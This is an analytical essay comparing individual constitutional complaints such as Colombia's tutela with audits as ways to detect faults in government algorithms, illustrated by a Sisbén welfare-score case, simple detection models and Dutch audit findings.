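# Individual Constitutional Complaints as a Way to Detect Failures in Government AI

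## What a fast constitutional complaint is and how it differs from an audit

An individual constitutional complaint asks a court to stop or repair the state's violation of the complainant's own fundamental rights. Many countries in Latin America and Europe have some version of it. Governments increasingly use software to decide who gets a benefit or a fine, and the software can fail without its operators noticing. The term "government algorithm" covers any software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person, from a fixed rule in a payment system to a machine learning model or a chatbot.

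The usual way to look for these faults is an audit, in which an overseer initiates an examination of a system or a sample of its decisions. A complaint is initiated by someone who believes the system has wronged them. The two may well catch different faults, and it is unclear which catches more of them or catches them sooner. Both matter here for their ability to surface a failure, which means making a fault known to someone with the power to correct the system, so a finding that stays in one family's case file does not count.

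Colombia has an unusually fast and open version of the complaint, the *acción de tutela*, or tutela, which dates from the 1991 Constitution. According to Taylor's *Expectations and Transformations of Colombian Constitutional Law* (2023), many Colombians wanted dramatic legal change from the constitution, but few imagined how much social change would come with it.

### One tutela, step by step

In July 2023 a woman of 90 and her son of 70 filed a tutela in Bogotá about a welfare score. *Sentencia T-308/24* (2024), a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, describes their history and calls them Manuela and Francisco to protect their privacy. They had lost their money in a fraud and then their rented flat, and had since moved between cheap hotels, shelters and El Dorado airport. Their combined fixed income was 260,000 pesos a month, roughly 65 US dollars.

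The score came from Sisbén, the national system that ranks households for social programmes. An interviewer visits the home and records the answers, and statistical scoring software computes a group, from A for the poorest to D. City officials told the pair that no interviewer or other person sets the result. A survey in August 2021, when they were renting a room for 900,000 pesos a month, had put them in C9, which means vulnerable but not poor. A housing programme they wanted accepted people from A1 to C8, so they missed it by one step. They sent at least seven petitions to various agencies between May 2022 and June 2023, and said they were always told that the classification was "immovable". The city's planning office also pointed out that a survey has to take place at the applicant's habitual residence, which is a hard condition to meet for people who sleep in an airport.

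Such a person can go to a judge with very few formalities. Article 86 of the Constitution, reprinted in the judiciary's manual, Rama Judicial's *ABCDE de la Acción de Tutela*, provides for the immediate protection of fundamental rights, whether the person files alone or through somebody else. Función Pública's *Decreto 2591 de 1991* (1991), the official text of the decree that regulates the tutela, gives the details. Under its articles 10 and 14, the complainant doesn't need a lawyer, a set form or a citation of the constitutional article at stake. Someone who cannot write, a minor, or anyone in an urgent situation can make the complaint to the judge orally.

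A tutela has no fixed deadline either. The decree gave people two months to file against a final court judgment, but the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-543/92* (1992) struck that limit down because the Constitution allows a tutela "at any time". Judges still expect people to file within a reasonable period. In Manuela and Francisco's case, the appeal judge held the two years since the survey against them, but the Corte Constitucional counted from their last petition, about 23 days before they filed.

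The defendant can be any public authority (article 5) or, in listed situations, a private body, such as a company that performs public functions (article 42). That could matter where a contractor runs the software. People often don't know which office is responsible for a score. Under article 13, if the complainant cannot identify the authority, the complaint is treated as filed against that authority's superior. Manuela and Francisco named the planning office and something they called "Sisbén Distrital". The constitutional court took the second name to mean the planning office and continued with the case.

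Article 6 bars a tutela against general, impersonal and abstract acts. This matters for algorithms because a scoring method set by regulation is such an act, so the complaint has to challenge what the method did to one household. If the rule itself violates a fundamental right, article 29 requires the judge to set it aside for that case only.

Tutelas go to ordinary judges, here a municipal criminal court. Allocation rules set which level of judge hears a case against which defendant, and these rules change. Sur's *El decreto 0799 de 2025 sobre reparto de tutelas* (2025), an opinion article, welcomes a July 2025 decree that sent tutelas against the president to circuit judges. The court admitted the case on 18 July 2023, the day it arrived, and asked the authorities to respond. Article 19 of the tutela decree gives an agency one to three days to report under oath, and under article 20 the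 judge takes the complainant's facts as true if no report comes. Article 20 is perhaps the most useful rule in that decree for a person who cannot inspect the software.

The answers in this case were quick but did not help much. The planning office replied that it only ran the surveys and passed the results to the national planning department, and did not hand out benefits. The city's social integration office, which does hand out benefits, replied that it had no control over scores. On 19 July, one day after the tutela was filed, it also answered a request for emergency help that Francisco had sent the previous December.

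A judge must rule within ten days (article 86 of the Constitution, article 29 of the decree). The judge refused the complaint on 2 August, the tenth working day. According to the Corte Constitucional's later summary, the judge based the decision on whether the planning office had answered the letters sent to it, and did not consider whether C9 was a sensible score for two people with no home.

The losing side has three days to appeal, and the higher judge has twenty days to decide (articles 31 and 32). The pair appealed on 9 August and lost again on 12 September. This time the court reasoned that a new survey could not take place because they had no dwelling with an address, which was the problem they had complained about.

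Every tutela then goes to the constitutional court, which reviews very few. Two justices choose the cases without giving reasons (article 33), although any other justice or the national ombudsman can ask for a second look at an excluded case. The full court still forms the selection chamber under its current rules, the Corte Constitucional's *Acuerdo 01 de 2025* (2025). The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-018/93* (1993) explained that the court's job in tutelas is to guide and consolidate case law, and that reviewing a set of rulings preselected for their importance does this better than compulsory review of them all. A small dispute can therefore become a national precedent, though most do not. The 2024 ruling on a judge who consulted ChatGPT, summarised in Herrera's *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, arose from a dispute over one child's health charges.

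The selection chamber picked Manuela and Francisco's file on 22 March 2024. A panel of three justices decided it on 29 July, a year and eleven days after the two had filed. The panel overturned both refusals. It found that the city had violated Manuela and Francisco's right to protection as vulnerable older people, because nobody had told them which services existed. Three of those services required no particular Sisbén score. The court ordered the social integration office to inform them, help them apply, and report to the first judge every three months.

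An official must comply with such an order within 48 hours, or the judge turns to the official's superior (articles 27 and 29). An official who disobeys can be held in contempt, which carries up to six months' arrest and a fine of up to twenty monthly minimum wages (article 52). The decree set no time limit for deciding on contempt, but the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-367/14* (2014) set the same ten-day limit.

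### Two ways for a case to fall away

Subsidiarity is the rule that a court admits a constitutional complaint only if no other adequate legal remedy exists. In Colombia the rule comes from article 86, and the judge considers the complainant's circumstances when deciding whether another remedy is adequate. A person facing irreparable harm can file anyway, but then has four months to bring the ordinary lawsuit (article 8). Complainants don't have to go through an administrative appeal first (article 9). In the Sisbén case, the Corte Constitucional found no judicial route for requesting a new classification. It added that even if the administrative courts could hear such a claim, sending two destitute old people there would be disproportionate.

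Some complainants are sent to the administrative courts instead. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-008/26* (2026), sixty people had filed tutelas against the national training school for judges, and part of the dispute concerned the use of generative AI in drafting administrative decisions. The court called the issue novel and accepted that it might affect fundamental rights, but held that this did not automatically make a tutela admissible and that the dispute belonged in the administrative courts. Admission therefore depends on how good the alternative remedy is for the particular complainant, so a serious software fault may never reach a tutela judge if the people it harms can bring an adequate lawsuit elsewhere.

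A case ends as moot when the authority has already given the complainant what he or she asked for. Manuela and Francisco asked for a new survey on 10 January 2024, and by their own count they had left the airport only days earlier. The planning office carried out the survey on 9 February, without a court order, and classified them as C8. This made their claim about the score moot. Colombian judges may still comment on a moot claim, and the constitutional court did so at length here, but it never decided whether C9 had been wrong.

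A labour court in Medellín admitted another Sisbén tutela on 31 January 2024, gave the agency two days to report, and closed the case as moot 12 days later, according to Juzgado Diecisiete Laboral del Circuito de Medellín's *Fallo de acción de tutela* (2024). This outcome is good for the complainant but close to useless for anyone hoping to learn what is wrong with the system, because an agency that gives in to each person who sues may never have to defend its method before a judge.

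### Relatives of the tutela in other countries

The tutela belongs to a family of Latin American complaints called the amparo, which goes back to nineteenth-century Mexico and varies widely between countries. In Costa Rica anyone can write to the constitutional chamber without a lawyer, which is close to the Colombian model, while the Mexican amparo is technical and has short filing deadlines. Germany's constitutional complaint, the *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, goes to the Federal Constitutional Court. The United States has no special complaint of this kind, so a person there brings an ordinary civil suit and argues that the state took away life, liberty or property without due process of law.

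| Complaint | Speed | Cost | Admission | Whom the ruling binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutela (Colombia) | Ten days, then twenty on appeal | No lawyer needed | No other adequate remedy, or irreparable harm | The parties |
| Amparo (Mexico) | Usually months | No court fee, but in practice a lawyer | Ordinary remedies first, with exceptions | As a rule, the parties |
| *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Germany) | Often more than a year | No court fee; a lawyer only for a hearing | Other courts first, then the court's own screening | All courts and public authorities |
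| Due process suit (US federal courts) | Often years | Filing fee, lawyers, often experts | A personal injury that the court can remedy | The parties, or a certified class |

Only the tutela and the most informal amparos are fast. The German complaint is cheap but slow, and the court declines the great majority of cases, often without giving reasons. Its advantage is that a successful complaint binds the whole state and can void a statute. The American suit is neither cheap nor fast.

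An ordinary lawsuit allows more time to investigate than a tutela does. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over EVAAS, a statistical model that scored them on their pupils' progress and led to some of them losing their jobs. The vendor treated its source code and method as trade secrets, so the teachers could not check their own scores. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) presents the case as a win on due process, but the 2017 ruling only let that claim go to trial, and the district then settled. The teachers had sued in 2014, and three years is a long time to wait for a ruling.

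### Kinds of audit

An audit differs from a constitutional complaint mainly in what the auditor can access. A public audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain, has a legal right to see an agency's files. It chooses its own subjects, can examine a whole programme, and reports to the legislature. It can recommend changes, but the agency may decline to make them.

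In a quality review, an agency checks a sample of its own decisions for errors. These reviews are routine and done by people with ready access to the files, but a reviewer who applies the same rules to the same data gets the same answer. The Corte Constitucional had made a similar criticism of earlier versions of Sisbén, because people who disputed a score could get a second survey, but it would use the same criteria and so produce the same result. Someone rechecking Manuela and Francisco's 2021 answers would have arrived at C9 and marked the decision correct.

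Much of the work of ombudsmen and data protection authorities starts with one person's complaint. It becomes an audit only when the office opens an inquiry into the system itself. An ombudsman can usually only recommend changes, whereas a European data protection authority can order an agency to stop processing personal data. Outside researchers, such as academics and journalists, have no such powers. They depend on freedom of information requests, leaks, or an agency willing to share its data, and trade secrecy like that in Houston can stop them entirely.

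Lyons and colleagues give the standard case for preferring audits. They argue that reviewing individual decisions may not expose problems embedded in an algorithm, such as a bias that leads to discrimination, whereas an audit can measure performance against predefined goals. Their short workshop paper reasons from Australian administrative law and has no data on detection, so it shows only that the argument is plausible. Predefined goals also limit what an audit can find. An auditor who samples scored households for accuracy will miss people nobody could survey because they had no address, unless someone thought of them beforehand.

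### Four measures

Comparing complaints with audits requires four measures: whether anyone finds the failure, how soon they find it, how well its extent is known, and whether someone corrects the system. The Sisbén case shows why a single verdict of success or failure would leave out too much.

The result on the first is mixed. The constitutional court (Corte Constitucional) found a failure to inform, which the pair had not complained about, and did not rule on the disputed score. Its press bulletin, *Los adultos mayores en situación de vulnerabilidad y habitanza de calle* (2024), mentions the score only as part of their allegations, so an official who read only the bulletin would not suspect a problem in the scoring system.

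Speed has to be measured from when the system began to treat someone wrongly, because counting from the day of filing makes the tutela look faster than it is. Manuela and Francisco told the planning office in November 2022 that their housing had changed and asked for an urgent visit, but the new survey came more than fourteen months later. The tutela ruling during that period took ten days and did not change their score.

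Extent means how many people the fault affects, and which people. A single complaint gives almost no information about this. The ruling contains no estimate of how many other homeless people in Bogotá had an outdated score, and the court did not need one to decide the case.

A correction can help only the complainant or reach everyone the system handles. The pair moved up one step, to C8, but still did not qualify for Colombia Mayor, a national income programme for older people that stops at C1. The court urged the two city offices to give older people in a similar position full information in future, but it did not order any change to the address requirement or to how Sisbén computes a score.

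## What complaints and audits can each detect in theory

Bogotá's planning office learned about Manuela and Francisco only because they kept writing to it. Nobody there was looking for people like them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) names two ways of learning what an agency gets wrong: police patrols, which search for problems, and fire alarms, which rely on people to complain.

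In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's activities for departures from what the law intended. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse the agency of breaking the rules, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which scholars often accused of neglecting oversight, had sensibly chosen fire alarms. A patrol spends time on activities that turn out to be fine, and because it covers only a sample, it misses violations that are hurting someone. With an alarm, the people who are hurt do the searching and bear much of the cost.

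In this sense, an audit of a government algorithm is roughly a patrol and a tutela is roughly an alarm. The comparison is loose because an organised interest group can follow an agency all year and see many of its decisions, while a person with a wrong welfare score sees only their own. Alarms also need someone to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that legislators sometimes have to step in before the procedures work, and that researchers knew far less about legislators' choices to do so than about the procedures. A tutela removes that problem because a judge has to answer within ten days, but the order normally applies to one household and leaves the software unchanged.

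*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) turns the fire-alarm metaphor into a formal account of what legislators can learn from oversight. People also raise false alarms, so whoever hears an alarm has to judge whether it is real.

### Hearings as quality control

In the United States, the usual way to flag a wrong welfare decision is a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Simon observes in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that the ruling's idea of fairness centred on claims that individuals bring to get relief for themselves.

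The administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw attacked that idea in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) restates his position and adopts it for government AI. On this "managerial" view, an agency that decides millions of claims owes claimants a working system of quality control, and individual appeals probably do little to improve the system's overall accuracy.

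One reason is that the few people who appeal are unrepresentative. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had made this point a year earlier. *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) noted that claimants often lack the money or technical help to prepare a claim properly, let alone appeal a refusal. ACUS advised agencies to set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to improve. The agencies were to use statistical methods, distinguish wrong conclusions from poor fact-gathering and procedural lapses, and identify the office or even the official responsible. ACUS also asked them to find out how far a claimant's resources, social status and access to representation affected the result. Appeals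 alone cannot show this because the people with the fewest resources often don't appeal. A later ACUS recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, keeps the same approach and describes quality assurance as an internal way to find both errors in single cases and systemic problems.

Mashaw had a further reason, based on the kind of case that reaches a judge. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) examined the consequences of error in Social Security disability claims. An average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so by simple arithmetic a gain of one percentage point in accuracy would justify spending 60% more on administration. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because some errors are much worse than others. It is a terrible mistake to find a woman in a coma fit for work, but a small one to refuse a 55-year-old with high blood pressure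 and a bad back, whose case could fairly go either way. He thought most of the cases judges heard were marginal, and concluded that hearings served more to make the outcome acceptable than correct.

This also means reversal rates are not error rates. *Social Security Hearings and Appeals*, a 1978 book by Mashaw and colleagues, argued that if only borderline cases are appealed, a fresh review should reverse about half of them even when the first decision-makers do their job well. *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (1983), a review essay on Mashaw's later work, quotes this point and adds that the 1978 book traced much of the actual 50% reversal rate to differences between judges.

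The argument about close cases applies poorly to software. A human examiner will rarely refuse someone in a coma, but a program that treats a blank field as a zero, or matches a claimant to a stranger's records, can refuse even the clearest case. Complaints about a faulty algorithm may therefore involve far more obvious errors than disability appeals did in the 1970s. The other half of the argument, about who appeals, still applies.

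Mashaw did not think that quality review worked well as practised, either. Reviewers of disability judges noted only fairly clear errors, did so too late to correct a wrong award, and did not send the case back to the judge who had made the mistake. A randomised experiment at the US veterans' appeals board has tested whether a better-run review reduces errors.

### Testing software against human decisions

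Checking a sample of files requires a standard for the right answer. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose using ordinary human decisions as that standard, a method they call prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it reserves a random set of cases for staff to decide without the tool, then compares the results with decisions staff made with the tool's help. One of their examples is Insight, a text-analysis program that flags possible errors in disability decisions. The agency would switch it off for a random set of cases and see what changed.

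The method's value comes mostly from choosing the cases at random. The Social Security Administration had tried to evaluate another technique, which groups similar cases together, by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho object that the volunteers may have had more enthusiastic managers. Random assignment rules out that explanation, and if the agency keeps reserving cases, it can notice when a model becomes less accurate because claimants or their circumstances have changed. The agency can also test a contractor's product this way without seeing the code.

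Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that staff who learned the job with Insight may look only for the problems it flags, so their decisions may match its results even when both are wrong. People who fear for their jobs may also work unusually hard on the reserved cases to make the software look bad, and its supporters may do the opposite. Engstrom and Ho suggest using staff whose experience predates the tool and having teams do the reviews. The method suits software that replaces or assists human judgement. With a scoring formula such as Sisbén's, no official sets the result, so there may be no ordinary human decision to compare it with.

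Their case for benchmarking rests partly on how poorly individual claims expose systematic faults. The Quick Disability Determination model, for example, predicts which applications are likely to succeed and sends them to a fast track. Applicants it picks get their money early and have no reason to sue. Applicants it passes over and the agency later refuses will fight the refusal, and the model becomes a side issue. The remaining applicants were passed over but eventually won. The model probably misclassified some of them, and waiting months for benefits can be a real hardship, but hardly any would find a suit worth bringing because they receive back pay and would need expert witnesses to show what went wrong.

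Complaints even more plainly miss errors in a person's favour. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine learning tool, trained on four million past decisions, to clear holds on unemployment claims. According to Ho and colleagues, the tool either released a claim or left it for a human to review, and officials stressed that it denied nobody benefits. Projected weekly error rates over its six months of use ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Someone the tool wrongly paid would not have complained, so no complaint system, however cheap and fast, could have found those errors.

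### The reply on behalf of individual claims

The best argument for complaints is that auditors have to decide beforehand what to examine. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, note that problems with a deployed system may emerge only over time, and that it is not obvious in advance which groups will matter. People can complain about problems that no auditor thought to look for, and can report facts that nobody has on record.

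This is a serious problem for benchmarking. An official and a program that start from the same outdated survey will agree perfectly, as in a recheck of Manuela and Francisco's 2021 answers, and checking more files would not help.

An audit also depends on someone wanting it, whereas a complainant does not need the agency's permission. Engstrom and Ho concede that agencies have "little incentive to monitor when an AI solution has gone wrong", since they may be more interested in advertising successes. Wisconsin's state auditors recommended ongoing testing of the unemployment tool, but the agency refused. It apparently thought the auditors were asking it to retrain the model, which it considered necessary only after a change such as a new law.

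Complaints can also lead to audits. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened a telephone help service in 1974, with human staff. In 1978 a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office to test it, and the auditors found that staff answered about 96% of calls and that about 87% of the answers were correct. The IRS disputed the method of later audits and in 1988 built its own programme of test calls, which still runs. Ho and colleagues present this as the model of good evaluation, but they also say that close scrutiny from Congress prompted it, and that taxpayers' complaints often trigger such scrutiny.

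Engstrom and Ho also want to keep individual claims. They argue that if Insight misreads a particular impairment, the claimant should be able to seek a correction of the program as well as the benefit. The reply leaves open the quantitative question of whether enough of the affected people will come forward.

### A detection model

Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. Suppose also that the claim rate, the share of wrongly treated people who bring a complaint, is 2%, and that each person decides independently. The chance that none of the 100 complains is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one complaint is about 87%.

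If an auditor picks 300 of the 100,000 decisions at random, each has a 0.999 chance of being correct. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, which is much lower than the chance of a complaint. If the claim rate is 0.01%, however, the chance of a complaint falls to 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, and the audit is more likely to detect an error.

| Claim rate | Chance of at least one complaint | Random audit with the same chance |
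|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 10,000 decisions |
| 2% | 87% | 2,000 decisions |
| 0.3% | 26% | 300 decisions |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10 decisions |

Each wrong decision has some chance of producing a complaint, which is the claim rate, and some chance of being audited, which is the share of all decisions sampled. Complaints are the better detector when the claim rate is higher than the sampled share. An audit of 300 decisions in 100,000 covers 0.3%, so complaints are better whenever more than three wronged people in a thousand complain. This threshold does not depend on the number of errors, but the comparison matters less when errors are common. At Wisconsin's lowest projected error rate, 5.5%, a sample of 300 is all but certain to include an error.

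The model also overstates how much complaints detect, because it treats every complaint that arrives as a failure someone has noticed. If only one complaint in ten both leads a judge to find the fault and gets that finding to someone who can correct the software, the effective claim rate is 0.2%. The chance of success then drops from 87% to about 18%, and the audit of 300 again has the better chance. A complainant can also win without the court finding the fault. In an Arkansas case that Engstrom and Ho discuss, a court stopped a home-care algorithm because the state had failed to give proper notice of it, and nobody had to establish what was wrong with the formula.

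Unfounded complaints make valid ones harder to recognize. Suppose one in a thousand of the 99,900 people whom the software treated correctly complains anyway. The courts then receive about 100 unfounded complaints along with two valid ones. Judges who have refused the first fifty have some reason to expect the next to fail too.

Auditors can also fail to recognise a fault. Quality reviewers do so when they reuse the agency's own faulty rules or data, and the size of the sample is then irrelevant. The comparison should therefore be between the claim rate multiplied by the probability that a judge recognises the fault, and the sampled share multiplied by the probability that an auditor does. Nobody has good figures for either probability across systems, and both probably vary a great deal with the type of fault.

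Complaints can reveal a failure somewhat sooner than an audit if enough people complain. If the 100,000 decisions are made over one year and people complain as soon as they receive them, two complaints a year means that the first comes after about six months on average, which is earlier than an audit at the end of the year. With a claim rate of 0.01%, however, the average wait for the first complaint is a hundred years.

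### Estimating how many decisions are wrong

The expected number of justified complaints is the number of wrong decisions multiplied by the claim rate. Two justified complaints are therefore the expected result of four wrong decisions at a claim rate of 50%, 100 at 2%, or 20,000 at 0.01%. The complaints alone cannot show which of these is the case, and a third or fourth complaint would not help. An agency would need to know the claim rate, and to learn it, the agency would have to search uncontested decisions for wronged people who did not complain.

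A random sample doesn't have this problem, because the auditor knows how likely each decision was to be selected. The error rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, if the auditor can tell a wrong decision from a right one.

The estimate can still be poor. An auditor who checks 300 of these decisions will find no error about three times in four, and can then say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. That allows for almost 1,000 wrong decisions, ten times the real number. If the auditor finds one error, the best estimate is 333 wrong decisions, and the 95% interval runs from fewer than ten to more than 1,800. The auditor would need roughly 15,000 files to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within half its size. Small audits are good at measuring common errors but close to useless for rare ones, so a report of "no errors" in a few hundred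 files does not rule out rare errors.

### Faults that many cases share

The errors discussed so far were scattered, like a tired clerk's mistakes. Software errors tend to be more systematic. *Technological Due Process*, by the law professor Danielle Citron, makes this point in legal terms, arguing that automated systems combine individual decisions with rulemaking, two things that administrative law had kept separate.

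If a fixed rule contains an outdated income limit and gets all 100,000 decisions wrong, the courts can expect ten complaints even at a claim rate of 0.01%, and the chance of receiving none is about 1 in 22,000. The auditor does not need 300 files, because the first one contains the fault. Both methods are therefore almost certain to encounter the fault, but someone still has to recognise it. This is difficult because a judge who asks whether the agency treated the complainant like everyone else will find that it did. However, anyone who traces a single complaint to the faulty rule has also found the fault in every other case, which is never true of a clerk's one-off mistake.

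More often a fault affects a limited set of people, such as everyone without a fixed address. If all 100 wrong decisions have this one cause, the audit of 300 still has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, but an auditor who understands that case can search the database for the rest.

A shared cause can also keep everyone in a group from complaining. The 87% figure assumed that people decide independently whether to complain. Suppose instead that a legal aid office is equally likely to take up the problem, in which case 4% of the group complain, or never to hear of it, in which case nobody does. The average claim rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one complaint is now only about 49%. Random sampling avoids this problem because an auditor's chance of drawing a homeless person's file does not depend on whether homeless people talk to lawyers.

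### Finding a pattern in many complaints

A large collection of complaints may show more about how widespread a failure is than single complaints can. Regulators of vaccines, medical devices and consumer finance already run reporting systems. Dai and colleagues ask whether such a database could show that some group suffers more harm than others, even though nobody knows how many harmed people never report it.

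The test compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of everyone the system handles, μ₀, which is assumed to be known. The analyst picks a factor β, greater than 1, to set how over-represented a group must be to raise an alarm. For each group, the null hypothesis is that μ is below β × μ₀, and the alternative is that μ is above it. With β = 1.75, a group that makes up 10% of applicants should raise an alarm if it makes up more than 17.5% of reports.

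Reports arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary test after each one would eventually produce false alarms. Dai and colleagues offer several versions of the test that allow for this. One works like a gambler betting against the null hypothesis. The gambler's money grows when a report comes from the group being tested and shrinks when it doesn't, and if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler should not expect to get richer. With 29 groups and a tolerated error of 10%, the test flags a group once the gambler has 290 times the starting amount (29 divided by 0.1). This keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below 10%, however long the test runs.

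This shows only that a group is over-represented among reports. To relate reports to harm, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. This ratio differs slightly from the claim rate because it includes unfounded reports. Each group G has its own ratio, ρ(G). The group's relative risk, RR(G), is its rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population.

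Proposition 3.2 in their paper uses Bayes' rule to show that μ/μ₀ equals the group's reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate, which equals RR(G) × ρ(G)/ρ. A group can therefore be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. If ρ(G)/ρ is at most b, and the test shows that μ/μ₀ is at least β, then RR(G) must be at least β/b. In their example, b is 1.25, so no group's ratio is more than 25% above average, and β is 1.75. The relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means that the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the population as a whole.

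With stronger assumptions, the same data can yield an absolute rate of harm. Suppose a test with β = 1.5 flags a group in which unharmed members report as often as the average person and harmed members report twice as often. At least half of the group must then have been harmed. Dai and colleagues call these assumptions generous.

They first ran the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at highest risk. The test worked quickly and needed few reports, but someone had to know to look for myocarditis, and doctors' case studies had already raised that suspicion. The database also includes reports that health professionals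 and manufacturers must file by law, while courts receive no such mandatory reports about wrong welfare scores.

The second trial used 2019 mortgage data and is closer to a government decision about eligibility. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. The data covered 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No database of complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one under three patterns of reporting: people with good finances reported most, everyone who was refused reported, or people with bad finances reported most. With β = 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports respectively. The groups it flagged had suffered the harm about 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as the average applicant.

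Higher settings of β required more reports. At 1.8, the same version needed about 16,400 when people with good finances reported most, and in one run out of a hundred it had raised no alarm after 40,000. A faster version with a weaker guarantee failed in a more worrying way, by flagging groups that reported a lot but were hardly worse off than anyone else. With β = 1.6 and people in bad finances reporting most, it stopped after only 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

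Even the less demanding setting requires many more complaints than simple detection does. If only wronged people complained, 638 complaints at a claim rate of 2% would imply about 32,000 wronged people. An agency with 100 wrong decisions and two complaints could not use the test. Colombia has one advantage, because every tutela reaches the constitutional court and someone could in principle count them. The count would still need a reference population, and Sisbén's excludes people whom no interviewer surveyed.

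The test also detects only differences between groups. If an outdated income limit harms every group equally, each group has a relative risk of 1. With equal reporting, each group also files its expected share of the reports, so the test raises no alarm even though every decision is wrong.

### A harmed group that rarely reports

The assumption about b limits how much more readily than average a group may report, but not how much less readily. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but its report-to-incidence ratio is only 0.3 times the average, then by the identity behind Proposition 3.2, its share of the reports is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times what its size would predict. Such a group with 10% of the population files 6% of the reports. The test misses it, and more data won't help, because further reports only confirm that the group is under-represented. The test also misses any other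 group with doubled harm and less than half the average ratio, at every β above 1.

The opposite error is also possible. A group with average harm and twice the average ratio files double its expected share of reports, and a test with β = 1.75 will eventually flag it. Whether an alarm means harm therefore depends on b, which cannot be determined from reports alone. Dai and colleagues could calculate b in the mortgage simulation. The highest group ratio was 1.4 times the average under the most favourable pattern of reporting and 2.7 times under the least favourable, both above the 1.25 in their example.

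A general audit would probably miss the quiet group as well. Suppose the group contains 10,000 of the detection model's 100,000 people and 20 of its 100 wrong decisions, and its claim rate is 0.3 times the model's 2%, or 0.6%. The chance that at least one of the 20 people affected complains is about 11%, and the chance that a random audit of 300 includes at least one of them is about 6%. An auditor who already suspected this group could sample 2,000 of its members and would have an almost 99% chance of finding an error. The auditor would need a reason to suspect the group, but a single complaint might be enough.

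## What audits find, and a randomised test of quality review

The auditor in the detection model drew 300 decisions at random and looked for wrong ones. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office and not a court, instead picked a few systems and checked whether the agencies had them under control.

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit first needed a standard, because the Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) supplied one and advised ministers to take more account of questions from worried citizens. The report's conclusion that predictive and prescriptive algorithms had had "limited impact on private citizens to date" has not held up well. Eleven days before it came out, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which software helped to single out parents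 whom officials then wrongly accused of fraud.

Sixteen months later, the Netherlands Court of Audit published the results of applying its standard, in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose nine algorithms in current use, each at a different organisation. It looked for systems that affected many people or businesses and that an agency was likely to use irresponsibly, and it wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex software. One of the simple programs matched number plates to addresses so that traffic fines reached the right person. The housing benefit system paid automatically when an application met every condition, and passed the rest to an official. The police used one of the more complex systems to forecast where and when incidents were likely.

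The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the requirements: the traffic fine program, a check on benefit payments and a system that decides whether someone is medically fit to drive. The other six failed, but the Court looked for risky systems, so this failure rate is not an estimate for Dutch government algorithms in general.

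The police did not check their forecasting system for bias. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly. An audit office's legal right to see an agency's files is less useful when the agency doesn't know how its own software performs. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

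Hardly any of these problems would ever reach a judge. People are not told when too many civil servants can log in to a system, so they do not complain about it, but an auditor can find such a weakness before it hurts anyone. However, these findings are about safeguards, so an auditor who finds that the police did not check their forecasts for bias has not established whether the forecasts were biased, or how many people any bias affected.

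The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings with the agencies and to tell parliament before the summer about any further measures. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying". The court could ask the responsible minister to press them, but could not order them to act. It also warned against simply switching software off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

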